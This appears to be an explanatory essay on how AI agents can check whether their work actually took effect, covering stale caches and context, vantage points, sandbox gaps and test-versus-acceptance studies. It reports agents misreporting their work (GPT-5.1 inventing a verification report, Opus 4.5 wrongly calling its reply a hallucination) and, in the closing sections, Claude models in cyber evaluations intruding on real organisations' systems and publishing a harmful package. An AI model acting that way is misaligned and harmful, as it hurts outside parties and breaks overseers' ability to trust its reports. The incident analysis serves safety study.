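Waiting, purging the cache, or adding a random query string would not have helped here, because the origin itself had the old build. The same day, developers merged a first change that saved a publishable bundle after every successful build. The change did not publish the bundle, because the project still had to decide where to host the site. Someone who read only that the change had been merged could easily have assumed that the site was up to date.

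### The agent's context is a copy too

An agent's prompt is like a cache without expiry times. Suppose the shop's agent reads the price as $45 and starts writing the emails, and then the owner corrects the price to $44. The earlier tool result still contains $45 and nothing marks it as old, so all 200 emails may go out with the wrong price.

*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a read as a fixed premise. The agent keeps treating the value as current unless it reads again or receives a message about the change. The paper gives an example recorded on a live cluster of computers, where a faulty update had left three services running a bad software image. Agent A had to repair the services. Agent B had to take one of them and create a canary, a trial version that later receives a small share of the traffic, using the same image as the service. A listed the faulty services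 before the canary existed. B read the service's image at 4.5 seconds and created the canary at 6.1 seconds, and A repaired the service at 8.2 seconds.

Each agent acted correctly on what it had read, and both reported success, but the canary still had the bad image. A's final check listed the canary, but A judged it to be outside its task. No alarm went off because the canary was not yet receiving traffic.

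CoAgent puts the agents in a fixed order at the start. When one agent changes something that a later agent in the order has already read, the later agent receives a message with the new value and decides whether to repair its work. In the canary case, B corrected the image 6.4 seconds after A's write. Lyu and colleagues tested ten pairs of tasks chosen to conflict. Without coordination, the agents reached a correct final state in 13% of trials. With CoAgent, they came within about 5% of the result for agents that ran one after the other. The shortfall came from 5 trials in 100 in which an agent received the message but misjudged its relevance. Because some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone, CoAgent holds them until every agent earlier in the order has finished.

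Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, repair the prompt directly. They define an observation oᵢ as stale at step j if it is still in the agent's context Cⱼ and differs from what a new read of the same resource R would return:

stale(oᵢ, j) ⇔ oᵢ ∈ Cⱼ ∧ oᵢ ≠ readⱼ(R)

In one example, an agent reads in a shop's settings that free shipping starts at an order of 100. Someone lowers the threshold to 50 without the agent's knowledge. When a user then asks whether an order of 60 ships free, the agent answers no.

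When a tool result enters the agent's context, the program Concord records the result's source, the source's version, and the lines the result covers. When the source changes, Concord marks the results that depend on the changed lines as stale. Before the model can use a stale result again, Concord either patches in the change, if it is small, or removes the result and requires the agent to read the source again.

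To test this, Liu and colleagues made 40 question-answering tasks in which a file contained a false fact. Their program restored the true version as soon as the agent had read the file. They compared Concord with three alternatives: no help, an alert that the file had changed, and a tool that showed the exact change and that the agent had to use before answering. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 40.

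| Model | No help | Alert | Required look at the change | Concord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 26 | 36 | 40 |
| GLM 5.2 | 15 | 23 | 31 | 40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 | 31 | 38 | 40 |

The alert helped mainly when it led to another read. In the GLM 5.2 runs, the agent was right in 17 of the 18 cases where it read a file after the alert, but in only 6 of the 22 where it did not. Concord also used 46.4% fewer tokens (the units of text that models process) than the required look.

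The perfect scores come from short tasks with local files, where every edit went through a tool that Concord monitored. Concord would miss an edit made any other way, just as a web cache misses a write that bypasses it. It also does not update any summary or plan the agent has already based on the old result.

An agent's own edits also make its context stale. *StateTape* (2026) examined 403 decision points in the work of coding agents and found that 73.4% of the context's text was not needed at that point. Records that a later edit had made false accounted for 72.3% of this unneeded text, or about 53% of the whole context. A harness can identify these records from the agent's log of writes.

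A model with the full history in its prompt may still fail to work out the current state. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave models logs of 2,048 operations, such as transfers of parcels between slots in a warehouse, and asked about the current state. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18 correctly, and 9 of its other responses hit the length limit. Given a snapshot of the current state instead, both models answered all 40 correctly.

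*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) tested what happens when an agent's notes go out of date, using two small models. The agent had to archive unlocked files and leave locked ones alone, while a background job occasionally reversed a file's lock. The job reported each reversal but not the resulting state. In one test, the agent's note correctly described a file as unlocked, and the job then locked it. Without reasoning before it acted, Qwen3-8B still moved the file in 31 of 75 cases, compared with 36 when the lock had not changed. With reasoning, it moved the file in 21 cases, compared with 52 when the lock had not changed.

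The researchers also asked Qwen3-8B directly whether files were locked and scored its answers on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Without reasoning, it scored 0.99 when the last value written in the history was current, but 0.28 when that value was out of date. A score below chance means the model tended to give the old value. Reasoning raised its score on outdated values to 0.77. The other model, Qwen3.5-9B, scored 0.56 on outdated values with or without reasoning. Because another process made the changes, these results do not measure how well agents keep track of their own updates.

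Reasoning helps, but a new read is more dependable when one is possible. The shop's agent should read the price again just before it sends the emails, even if the answer is already in its prompt.

Some stale copies are in the prompt before the agent does anything. Coding projects often include an instruction file that the harness loads at the start of each session. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that one such file, in the Codex CLI repository, told agents for 24 days to update a document that no longer existed. Agents receive the file as an instruction but the project's code as tool output, which models learn to treat as information. In one example, the agent noticed that the file and the code disagreed and followed the file anyway. When a sentence was added telling it to follow the existing code in such cases, it did.

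Agents do not always point out such conflicts. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) found that agents acted on an outdated line in two of the three cases it tested. The agent cited the instruction file before acting in only 2 of the 133 runs where this happened. In the third case, the bug report or a quick look at the project led the agent to the right file, and the outdated line did no harm.

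### Choosing which copy to test

A check that a change is stored should bypass every cache and read the official record, while a check that the change is visible should go through the caches, using the ordinary address without a query string or special headers. A published page is worth checking both ways, because comparing the results shows where a fault lies.

A version marker makes the comparison clearer. Each time the build system generates the site, it writes an identifier such as "build 417" into the page, and the content system adds the revision number of the product record. The marker should be in the page itself so that a cache stores and returns it with the price. If a separate script file supplies part of the content, it needs its own marker, because a browser can combine a new page with an old script.

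The check then has four steps:

1. Before the change, note the page's lifetime and the marker it should have afterwards. If the page or its name is new, do not look it up yet.
2. After the change, load the page directly from the origin, or with a random query string, and read the marker and the price.
3. Load the ordinary address in a fresh browser session and read them again.
4. Compare the two markers.

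| Marker when bypassing the cache | Marker at the ordinary address | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | The site has not published the new version | Check the publishing step, since a purge will not help |
| New | Old | A cache still has the old copy | Purge it or wait, then repeat step 3 |
| New | New | The new version is visible from here | Confirm that the price is right |
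| Old | New | The requests reached servers with different versions | Find out which servers still have the old one |

In the second row, the visibility verdict is "unknown" until the longest cache lifetime on the path has passed. If the old marker is still there after that, the verdict is "absent", and some cache is keeping the page longer than it should. Even when both markers are new, the agent needs to check the price separately, because build 417 could have a bug that displays $40.

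Loading the new marker in a browser from the ordinary address shows only that the caches between that browser and the origin are no longer serving it the old copy. A customer in another city may reach a different server of the content delivery network that will keep serving the old copy for a few more minutes.

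## Choosing where to look from

When the shop's agent loads the ordinary address in a fresh browser and sees $45, it has checked only what one visitor sees, on one device and network in one location. Customers use other devices and networks, and some may live in other countries. Whoever builds the check has to decide which vantage points to include and how many are enough.

The notation used so far can take this into account. If the world is in state S′ and someone looks from vantage point v, the observation is

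o = h(S′, v)

where h stands for everything between the system and the viewer, such as networks, filters and account permissions. Two agents at different vantage points can get different observations of the same state, and both can report them truthfully. The formula also implies a requirement for any check: the view from v must differ depending on whether the success condition is true or false.

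### Why one address gives different answers

Some addresses work only on the agent's own machine. On nearly every computer, the name "localhost" means that computer itself. An agent that builds a page for the shop's sale can run a small web server, open "localhost:8000" and see the page it wanted. If it puts that link in the emails, each customer's browser will look for a server on the customer's own device and almost certainly find none. Addresses that begin with 192.168 can work on other devices too, but only within the same home or office network.

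The result of a name lookup can also depend on the network it's made from. Many companies run a private version of DNS, where a resolver on the company's network returns the address of an internal server, while public resolvers return a different address for the same name, or none. An agent on the company's network can therefore open a page that no customer can find, and an agent outside it may conclude that a service the staff use every day doesn't exist.

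A firewall can cause the same two errors. It passes or blocks traffic according to rules about, for example, which network the traffic comes from. Many firewalls discard blocked requests without replying, so the agent waits until its request times out, just as it would if the server had crashed.

Some sites block visitors from certain countries. Others filter visitors by who owns their network address and what traffic has come from it before. Filtering by address particularly affects agents, because many run on rented servers in data centres. A site that tries to block automated traffic may show them an error or a test to check that they are human, while people on home connections get the normal page.

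What an agent sees can depend on the account it is logged in to, even when the network makes no difference. In the AI Village, GPT-5.1 published a blog post that most visitors could not open. *GPT-5.1*, a profile by AI Digest, which runs the Village, quotes the agent's description: "my owner view is perfect but most public routes 404" (404 is the code for a missing page). Opening the post in a private browsing window would have removed the login and probably revealed the problem, even from the same network and location.

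### When the monitor and the users disagree

Engineers of large computer systems call one form of this problem gray failure. *Paper review. Gray Failure* (2019) summarises a 2017 paper by Peng Huang and six colleagues that described it. Cloud services have spare components to replace failed ones, but the spares help only if something detects the failure. Partial faults, such as slow responses or random message loss, can go undetected.

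The defining feature of gray failure is differential observability, meaning different observers get different evidence about whether a system works. Typically, the system's own monitor shows no fault while some of its users can't get their work done. *Harnessing System Observability for Modeling and Detecting Gray Failures*, the abstract of a later talk, treats this as the key feature and presents Panorama, a detector based on it. The Paper Trail's *Gray Failures* (2020) gives the example of a service that works well for probes inside its data centre while users outside have spent an hour trying to get requests through an overloaded firewall.

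AWS's *Gray failures*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, shows with numbers how a monitor can miss a problem. Three applications use one system, with average response times of 50, 53 and 56 milliseconds. The overall average is 53, and an alarm goes off if it exceeds 60. Then the first application's average rises to 70. The overall average becomes

(70 + 53 + 56) / 3 ≈ 59.7

so the alarm stays off, although the first application now waits 40% longer and may start to abandon requests. With n equally busy users, one user's response time has to rise by n × (60 − 53) milliseconds before the average reaches the threshold. For 3 users that is 21 milliseconds, and for 200 users it is 1,400. The more users a system has, the worse things can get for one of them before the average reveals it.

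If a mailing service handles a million emails in an hour and loses all 200 of the shop's, its overall delivery rate falls by only 0.02 percentage points. So a status page that shows normal operation is weak evidence that any particular customer's mail is getting through.

Adding monitors doesn't help if they all check the same wrong place. In another example from AWS, servers in three separate zones all use a database in one zone. A network fault breaks some of the connections from the first zone to the database. The checks on the servers, the database and the load balancer (which distributes requests among the servers) all pass because none of them tests those connections. Only the application that needs the connections detects the failure. AWS concludes that the users of a system need their own means of detecting such faults.

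### Eight versions of one repository

In November 2025, the agents in the AI Village had the goal of starting blogs, but several of them spent days helping o3 repair an automated workflow in a code repository. According to AI Digest's *Start a Substack and join the blogosphere* (2025), at least 17 runs in a row failed. One reason was that o3 had been editing a file in a duplicate folder nested inside the project. o3 could see its edits, but they never reached the file the workflow used.

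The agents then compared notes and found more disagreements. When they listed the repository's commits (its saved changes), they got different lists. Some saw a folder called "scripts" and others didn't. Gemini 3 Pro counted 8 different versions among 11 agents. They also disagreed about the comments under o3's farewell post. o3 saw 9 and Claude Haiku 4.5 saw 7, while GPT-5.1 saw a heading with a count of 10 but no comments below it. The agents named the problem "Schrödinger's Repository" and published posts about living in "divergent realities".

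There is a more ordinary explanation for the repository. AI Digest's *Gemini 3 Pro* describes the agents' computers as isolated containers that could not share files with each other. Git, which tracks the versions of a project, keeps a complete copy of the history on each computer, and the command "git log" reads that copy without contacting the server. Eleven agents who had last updated their copies at different times and made their own changes would get different lists even if nothing was wrong. The comment counts may have differed for similar reasons, since readers and agents were still adding comments, and one count may have included replies that another left out.

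A language model wrote AI Digest's summary of the episode and its profiles of individual agents, and AI Digest warns that both might contain inaccuracies. Human accounts give more reason to doubt that the platforms were at fault. In *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, Kozobarich and Horwitz, outside observers who have followed the Village for many hours, report that its director, Adam, told the agents that their supposed bugs were mainly user error. Gemini 3 Pro did not accept this and asked for a human volunteer, but the bugs could not be reproduced. It eventually agreed with Adam, saying "The environment is stable. We are clumsy." Another "bug" began when Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to click a chat icon that did not exist and opened the calculator.

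The correction covered the agents' bug reports in general, so it does not explain each of the different comment counts. But the agents could have tested the simpler explanation first. All 11 could have run "git fetch", which downloads the current history from the server, and then compared the identifiers they saw for the server's latest commit. To check the comments, they could have opened the same address at the same minute without logging in.

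GPT-5.1 responded by writing procedures for working across the different environments, which required agents to state the vantage point of each claim and to write "BLOCKED" with a reason when they could not proceed. For the shop, such a claim might read, "At 14:05, logged out, from a data centre in Ohio, the ordinary address showed $45." This is a narrower claim than "the page is up to date", but another agent that sees $40 can compare the two observations instead of arguing about which price is real.

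An agent can say where it looked from without having looked. GPT-5.1 later invented a verification report about a proposed code change that did not exist. According to its AI Digest profile, it confessed and then adopted git fetch as its "hard source of truth". Agents should therefore include the raw output that supports a claim, because it is easier to check against the harness's log than the claim alone.

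### A pull request that half the agents could not find

On February 17, 2026, day 322 of the Village, about half the agents said that a pull request from GPT-5.2 existed and half said that it didn't. A pull request is a proposal to merge changes into a project, and each one has its own page on GitHub, which hosted the repository. AI Digest reports that both groups had a point, because only logged-in viewers could see the page.

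GPT-5.2 had reason to trust its own view, since it had made the pull request. AI Digest's *GPT-5.2*, a profile of the agent, describes a "ghosted" pull request, possibly this one, that the agent kept insisting existed until git fetch proved it right. Git can fetch a pull request without the web page because GitHub stores its commits under a name that git can access directly. A successful fetch confirms that the proposed changes reached the server, but not that a logged-out reviewer can open the page. That is a separate condition for success, and it was not met here.

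A logged-out view can also mislead. In July 2026, GPT-5.2 was told to get as many YouTube views as possible. AI Digest reports that after it uploaded a few videos, logged-out viewers began to see "Video unavailable", and later a request to sign in to prove they were not bots. The server still returned the success code 200, so checking only the code would not have revealed the problem. GPT-5.2 noticed it by reading the page's contents and stopped uploading. It then spent months collecting evidence of the block and finished with about 188 views.

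But whether a site asks visitors to prove they aren't bots depends on the visitor as well as the video. In November, a Village administrator hinted that unusual traffic might have caused the block. If so, people at home may have been able to watch the videos all along. Opening a popular video from another channel in the same logged-out browser would help to show whether the cause is the visitor or the video. If that video is also blocked, the problem probably lies with the viewer's network. Someone with a phone on mobile data could then test the agent's own videos.

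### A reply that seemed to be missing

An agent that looks from the wrong place can also conclude that it never did something it had done. On November 26, 2025, a reader, Zack M. Davis, commented on a blog post by Claude Opus 4.5 to ask whether the agent was too gullible for long tasks. The next morning Opus 4.5 replied and told the other agents it had replied.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 mistook this for news about its own blog. It searched the comments on all four of its posts, found nothing from Davis, and announced the day's fourth "false completion", the agents' term for a task wrongly reported as done. The comment was on Opus 4.5's blog, where Sonnet 4.5 had not looked.

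Opus 4.5 worked out that the comment would be on its own post, but it now doubted that it had replied and went to check. The view it opened showed a comment icon with the number 1 beside it. When it clicked the icon, the blogging platform, Substack, opened an empty form for a new reply. Opus 4.5 took the empty form as proof that no reply existed, told the others that it had hallucinated the first one, and posted another. It didn't go to the post's main page until it tried to view the new reply, and there it found both.

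This was a false failure, and the agent created a duplicate by repeating the action. The form looks the same whether or not a reply exists, so it could not show whether the action had worked. The number 1 was better evidence, and it indicated that a reply existed.

Bayes' rule shows how little a failed search can mean. Suppose an agent's record of posting a reply is right 95% of the time, and a certain view shows an existing reply with probability q. If the agent looks and finds nothing, the chance that the reply exists is

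0.95(1 − q) / (0.95(1 − q) + 0.05)

For the empty form, q is 0, so the chance that the reply exists stays at 95%. With q at 90%, the chance is still 66%. The view has to be very reliable before an empty form means the reply probably doesn't exist. With q at 99%, the chance drops to 16%. An agent can roughly estimate q by opening a comment that it knows has a reply. If the same view shows an empty form there too, the agent should treat the result as "unknown" and look elsewhere before it acts again.

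The mistake also persisted after evidence against it appeared. Opus 4.5 published a post about gullibility that mentioned an earlier reply had turned up but still called the first reply a hallucination. It withdrew the claim about an hour after its failed check, when another reader pointed out the error. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes a similar retreat during a game in which some agents were secret saboteurs. Sonnet 4.5 revealed its role in the public chat and then denied having done so. Opus 4.5 had noticed the message, and another agent produced the timestamped logs, but some agents could not find the message, and Opus 4.5 apologised for spreading unverified information.

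### How much one location misses

Scans of the whole internet give a sense of how much location matters. In *On the Origin of Scanning*, Wan, Izhikevich and colleagues (2020) tried to contact nearly every public IPv4 address simultaneously from universities in Australia, Brazil, Germany, Japan and the United States, and from Censys, a company that regularly scans the internet. They repeated the scan three times in late 2019 and counted a server as live if at least one location got a proper response from it.

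With one attempt per address, a single location missed an average of 1.6% to 8.4% of ordinary web servers, depending on the location. The range was 1.5% to 4.6% for encrypted web servers and 8.3% to 18.2% for SSH, a service for remote login. About half of all misses were temporary, while in a third of all misses the same location failed in all three rounds.

Many of the lasting failures came from the scanning address's reputation. Censys persistently failed to reach 5% of ordinary web servers, far more than the universities did, and its coverage rose by more than 5.5% when it scanned from a fresh address. It could not reach 43% of the servers in Bangladesh, mainly because one hosting company blocked it. Checking can also cause a block. During one scan, a German university's network answered every location for the first two hours, then blocked all of them except a Stanford group that spread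 its requests over 64 addresses.

Whether a server could be reached sometimes depended on the country the request came from. About 1% of web servers in Japan and 2% in Australia answered only requests from within the country. More than 100 American networks, mostly small financial, healthcare and utility companies, could not be reached at all from Brazil. A group of servers in Washington State responded only to requests from Brazil, but with a page titled "Blocked Site". A program that counted any response as success would have wrongly recorded those sites as available only from Brazil.

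These figures are several years old and come from mass scans, which many networks screen more strictly than a single page load, so they aren't error rates for an agent checking one shop. They suggest that a nearby vantage point isn't necessarily a good one. For about 23% of networks, the location with the worst coverage in one round had the best in another.

### How many vantage points are enough

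Suppose a fault stops the shop's page from loading for a share f of customers' networks, and the shop checks from n networks chosen independently and at random. The chance that every check misses the fault is

P(miss) = (1 − f)ⁿ

If f is 10%, one vantage point misses the fault 90% of the time, and five all miss it 59% of the time (0.9⁵). To detect it with 90% probability, the shop needs at least ln(0.1) / ln(0.9) ≈ 21.9 vantage points, which rounds up to 22.

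| Share of networks affected | Chance that one point misses it | Chance that five points miss it | Points needed for a 90% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 3% | 4 |
| 20% | 80% | 33% | 11 |
| 10% | 90% | 59% | 22 |
| 1% | 99% | 95% | 230 |

Real vantage points are rarely independent. If the shop rents 22 servers from four providers, and all servers at one provider share the same route to the page, the 22 servers are equivalent to only about four independent points. They would miss the fault 0.9⁴, or 66%, of the time. They are also not a random sample of customers' networks. Servers in data centres will not detect a fault that affects only mobile networks, however many the shop rents.

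In scans by Wan and colleagues, with one attempt per server from each location, a single location missed a median of 4.5% of ordinary web servers. If misses were independent, two locations would miss 0.2% (0.045²) and three would miss 0.009%. Adding locations helped a great deal, but the measured medians were still 1.7% and 0.9%, because a server that blocks one visitor often blocks others too.

In a follow-up, three internet providers in the same Chicago data centre gave worse coverage than any other set of three vantage points, though the gap to the median set was only 0.4%. Repeating a request immediately from the same place added little. When either of two back-to-back attempts failed, both did more than 93% of the time. Wan and colleagues recommend using two or three varied locations, or waiting between attempts if only one location is available.

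Agents that share information are not independent observers. Kozobarich describes how agreement among Village agents begins to feel like evidence, and cites a case from "Agents of Chaos" in which two agents relied on the same possibly compromised signal and treated their agreement as redundancy. For about a year, the Village agents believed that only administrators could publish sites through GitHub Pages. AI Digest reports that the belief was wrong and that correcting it meant changing 18 files of the agents' handbook. Agreement among agents who had read that handbook was therefore no better evidence for the belief than one agent's statement.

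More vantage points also bring more false alarms. Wan and colleagues estimate that a single attempt missed 2.7% of web servers for temporary reasons. If each of 22 vantage points had that same independent chance of failing to load a working page, at least one would fail 1 − 0.973²², or 45%, of the time. So when one load in 22 fails, it is worth trying again after a pause, from the same place and from another network, before reporting a fault.

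The calculation applies when nobody can guess where the fault is. When the shop can guess, choosing the right kind of view matters more than the number of views. If the new price is still a draft, every logged-out visitor sees the old one, so one logged-out check will find a problem that twenty-two checks from the editor's account would miss.

### A procedure for the shop

1. Name the audience in the success condition, and list how it differs from the agent in network, location, account and device.
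2. Look once from the account that made the change, to confirm that the system stored it.
3. Open the ordinary address without logging in, from a machine outside the agent's network.
4. Look as the intended recipient would, using a test account or inbox that belongs to the shop.
5. Add locations or networks where a difference is likely or a missed fault would be expensive.
6. If a view shows nothing, test it on something that should be visible there, such as an older product page.
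7. Record the vantage point, the time and the raw result of each look.

The costs differ widely, so most shops will use only some of these views for a routine change.

| Vantage point | What it can reveal | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The editor's account | Whether the system stored the change | One page load |
| Logged out, on another network | Drafts, private settings and links that work only on the agent's machine | One page load and access to an outside connection |
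| A test customer's account | Prices and messages that depend on the account | Setting up the account and keeping its orders out of the sales figures |
| Test inboxes at the customers' main mail providers | Missing emails and emails in the spam folder | One account per provider, and time to read them |
| A phone on mobile data | Blocks on data-centre traffic, and faults in the mobile page | A few minutes of a person's time |
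| Servers in several countries | Regional blocks and network faults | Rent, upkeep and more false alarms |

For the price change, the editor's view and one logged-out view are usually enough. If a bot check blocks the logged-out browser, the agent should not try to get around it. It should report "unknown" for that view and ask a person to look from a phone.

The emails need more care. If 120 of the 200 customers use one mail provider and 50 use another, a test inbox at each covers the providers of 170 people. The shop has to add the two test addresses to the list in its success condition, or the check for unintended recipients will fail. If the email reaches both inboxes, that is good evidence that neither provider rejects it outright. Spam filters can also consider each person's past mail, so some customers may still find the email in another folder. For an important notice, the shop can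 ask a few customers whether it arrived.

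## Allowing for differences between a sandbox and the real system

Checking from outside doesn't help if you check the wrong system. Many agents work in a sandbox, where an action can succeed even though it would fail on the real system. Less often, an agent believes it is in a sandbox while its actions reach real people.

### What a sandbox changes

The table lists the usual differences and the error each tends to cause. "Too hopeful" means the agent thinks something works when it would fail in the real system, and "too gloomy" means the reverse.

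| What differs | Typical sandbox | Usual error |
|---|---|---|
| Network access | The sandbox blocks most outside connections | Too gloomy, since a sound program can't reach the services it needs. Too hopeful if a page that opens only on the agent's machine looks public |
| Credentials | The agent has a test account with full rights | Too hopeful, since the real account may not allow the action |
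| Data | A few invented records, all complete | Too hopeful, since real records have gaps, duplicates and odd characters |
| Software versions | The agent installs whatever it needs | Too hopeful if the real server lacks it, too gloomy if the sandbox has an older version |
| Clock | Wrong date, another time zone, or sessions too short for anything to expire | Either |
| Files | The sandbox deletes them when the session ends | Too hopeful, since the file existed when the agent checked |
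| Imitation tools | A stand-in accepts every request | Too hopeful, or too gloomy if the stand-in lacks a feature of the real tool |

Most of the entries are too optimistic because the people who build a sandbox usually want the agent to start work at once. They supply accounts, clean data and tools that work without trouble, and the agent's success then depends partly on these.

### A program that passes every test

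Suppose the shop asks its agent to write a program that emails customers whenever a price changes. The sandbox contains 20 invented customers and a simulated mailing service.

1. The agent installs a software library that fills in message templates.
2. It writes the program and 12 tests. One test changes a price and checks that the imitation service received 20 messages with the new price.
3. All 12 tests pass. The agent saves the program to the shop's repository and reports that price notices work.
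4. The owner copies the program to the shop's server and changes a price. The program stops at its first line because the server doesn't have the library. The agent had installed it by hand and never added it to the project's list of required software.
5. The owner installs the library and tries again. The mailing service refuses the request, because the key from the sandbox works only with the imitation.
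6. With a real key, the service accepts 100 messages and rejects the other 100. The shop's plan allows 100 an hour, and the imitation had no limit.

The result of a test depends on both the program and the environment it runs in. The agent showed that the program passed in the sandbox, but the shop needed it to work on its own server. Running more tests in the same sandbox would not have helped, because the sandbox supplied what the server lacked. Running the tests in a fresh sandbox built from only the saved files would have exposed the missing library. Only the real mailing service could have revealed the problems with the key and the sending limit.

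### How far passing tests predicts acceptance

Software projects offer some evidence on how far test results can be trusted outside the test environment, because the maintainers who decide which changes to accept apply standards that tests leave out. In its *Research Update* (2025), METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, compared test results with maintainers' standards. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. 38% of the agent's attempts (±19 percentage points) passed tests that the projects' developers had written and the agent could not see.

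METR's staff then reviewed one attempt for each of 15 tasks. None was ready to merge, including the four that had passed the tests. One of those four got the core function wrong, three had poor documentation, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own. The reviewers estimated that fixing each of the four would take 26 minutes on average, about a third of the 1.3 hours the original developers had needed for a typical task. These figures are rough because only four attempts passed and the reviewers came from outside the projects.

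The sandbox also affected the result in several runs, where the agent found the developers' finished solution on GitHub because the projects were public. METR excluded those runs. If it had counted them, the score would have included successes that the agent could not repeat on a new problem, for which no finished solution exists.

In a larger comparison by METR (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes and 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged in the past, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The AI-written changes came from five models and addressed 95 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses tests to decide whether an agent has fixed a real software fault. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68% to allow for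 differences in human judgement. For example, a model with an acceptance rate of 34% would have an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below the test score, compared with about 35 points without it. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

However, a rejected change can still work. The maintainers rejected changes for faults in the core function and damage to other code, but also for poor style and not following the project's conventions. They reviewed the changes without the projects' usual automatic checks, and the agents, unlike human contributors, could not respond to criticism. Nobody put the changes into use, so the studies measure acceptance more directly than whether the code would have worked in operation. They also provide little evidence about failures like the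 missing library, because in the 2025 study METR prepared the software in advance and ran the tests in the agent's own environment to avoid such differences.

*Agentic Software Engineering* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that many changes passed their unit tests, which cover small parts of a program, but failed the project's broader automatic checks. They failed because of style problems and hidden regressions, where the change broke something that had worked before.

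Tests can also reject good work. In an analysis of coding benchmarks, OpenAI warns that tests taken from a past change can be too strict, because they were written to check that change and not every valid solution. This seems to have been uncommon in METR's sample. Maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid change for only one problem.

The newest model in the 2026 comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may be different now. A February 2026 progress report by METR suggests that newer models speed up experienced developers, whereas those of early 2025 slowed them down. The numbers are a reason not to treat a passed test as an accepted change, but they aren't a reliable way to adjust the scores of today's agents.

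### Real effects that agents took for simulated ones

An agent that wrongly assumes its actions have no real effects can do more harm than one that overestimates how well its code works. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) reports that this mistake apparently occurred in the company's own tests. These were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional organisation's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt described the exercise as a simulation with no internet access, but the model did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the exercises.

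Anthropic began its search after OpenAI reported on July 21 that its models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, involving six runs, in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached by then had noticed the access.

The review had missed some transcripts. According to a fuller assessment that Anthropic published on September 9, a fourth incident, from January, was discovered in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, about 2%, and a Claude model reviewed those. This second search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. It covered far more material but still depended on a model recognising the problem in a transcript.

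The four models responded differently to what they saw.

| Model | How it interpreted the evidence | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The company was real, but must be part of the exercise | It continued in all four of its runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet was an elaborate simulation | It published a harmful package in PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it |
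| An internal research model | The internet was a sealed replica | It stopped after recognising a real company |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The machines belonged to the exercise | It tried to abandon the task eight times, but the command for doing so did not work |

The evidence that the system was real included genuine security certificates, real web addresses and the names of real companies. Early in its run, Mythos 5 noticed that the registry's protection against bots looked like the real internet, and reasoned that publishing the package there would be wrong. But it then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because it did not recognise the authorities that had issued the certificates, and partly because the system's clock gave the year as 2026, which was correct. A model whose training data mostly describe earlier years can mistake the true date for an invented one.

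Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could have read the evidence correctly by showing each tool output from the run to a separate copy of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. During the run, the model clearly labelled the evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. The corresponding figures for the research model were 66% and 31%, but they cover only the period when it was debating the question.

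Some of this difference could be reasonable. The copies had not seen the whole exercise, and a model that has read "no internet access" in its instructions should begin with doubts. Suppose it starts out 99% sure of a simulation, and each observation is three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After n independent observations, the odds that the internet is real are

3ⁿ / 99

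The probability is 45% with four observations and 71% with five, so a long run that keeps producing such observations should overturn even a strong initial belief. But the calculation assumes that the observations are independent, and one very good replica could explain them all. That was roughly the research model's conclusion, although the replica would have had to include much of the internet.

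### Whether the models believed it

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment, the effort to make models behave as intended. It said the models had received false information and had "arguably reasonably" believed it. Outside critics objected that this took the models' written reasoning at face value. They argued that a model that has learned to complete tasks may adopt whichever belief allows it to continue, so "it believed it was in a simulation" may only repeat the model's excuse. They proposed changing the evidence or the model's stated belief partway through a run to see whether its actions changed. They also pointed out that the July report compared three models in three different exercises, so it could not show which model was the most cautious.

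In its September assessment, Anthropic withdrew the earlier claim. It said it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about the models' beliefs from their own statements, and it attributed the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness as well as to the faulty setup. It also reported experiments of the kind the critics had asked for, in which researchers restarted runs from chosen points with small changes to what the model had just read.

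Adding evidence that the target was real, at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, changed its reasoning much more than its actions. The share of restarts in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%. The only evidence that made it give up its original plan in every restart was a line in the output stating outright that the host was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of the restarts.

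For Opus 4.7, the false assumption that mattered was about permission. The model already accepted that the company was real, and further proof made almost no difference. It acted against the company in about 69% of unmodified restarts and 67% of those with the added proof. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted reduced this to about 23%, and in most of those restarts the model only read and changed nothing. An explicit prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero.

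The research model's decision to stop, which looked encouraging in July, may have been luck. When Anthropic restarted the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

These experiments show that an honest misunderstanding does not fully explain the behavior, at least for Mythos 5, but they do not establish that the model knew the truth and hid it. Anthropic found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading, and only weak hints of unstated doubt in its internal activity. Anthropic also found no single cause in training. One possible contributor is that many training environments really are simulations, so a model may have learned to assume it is in a simulation when it is unsure.

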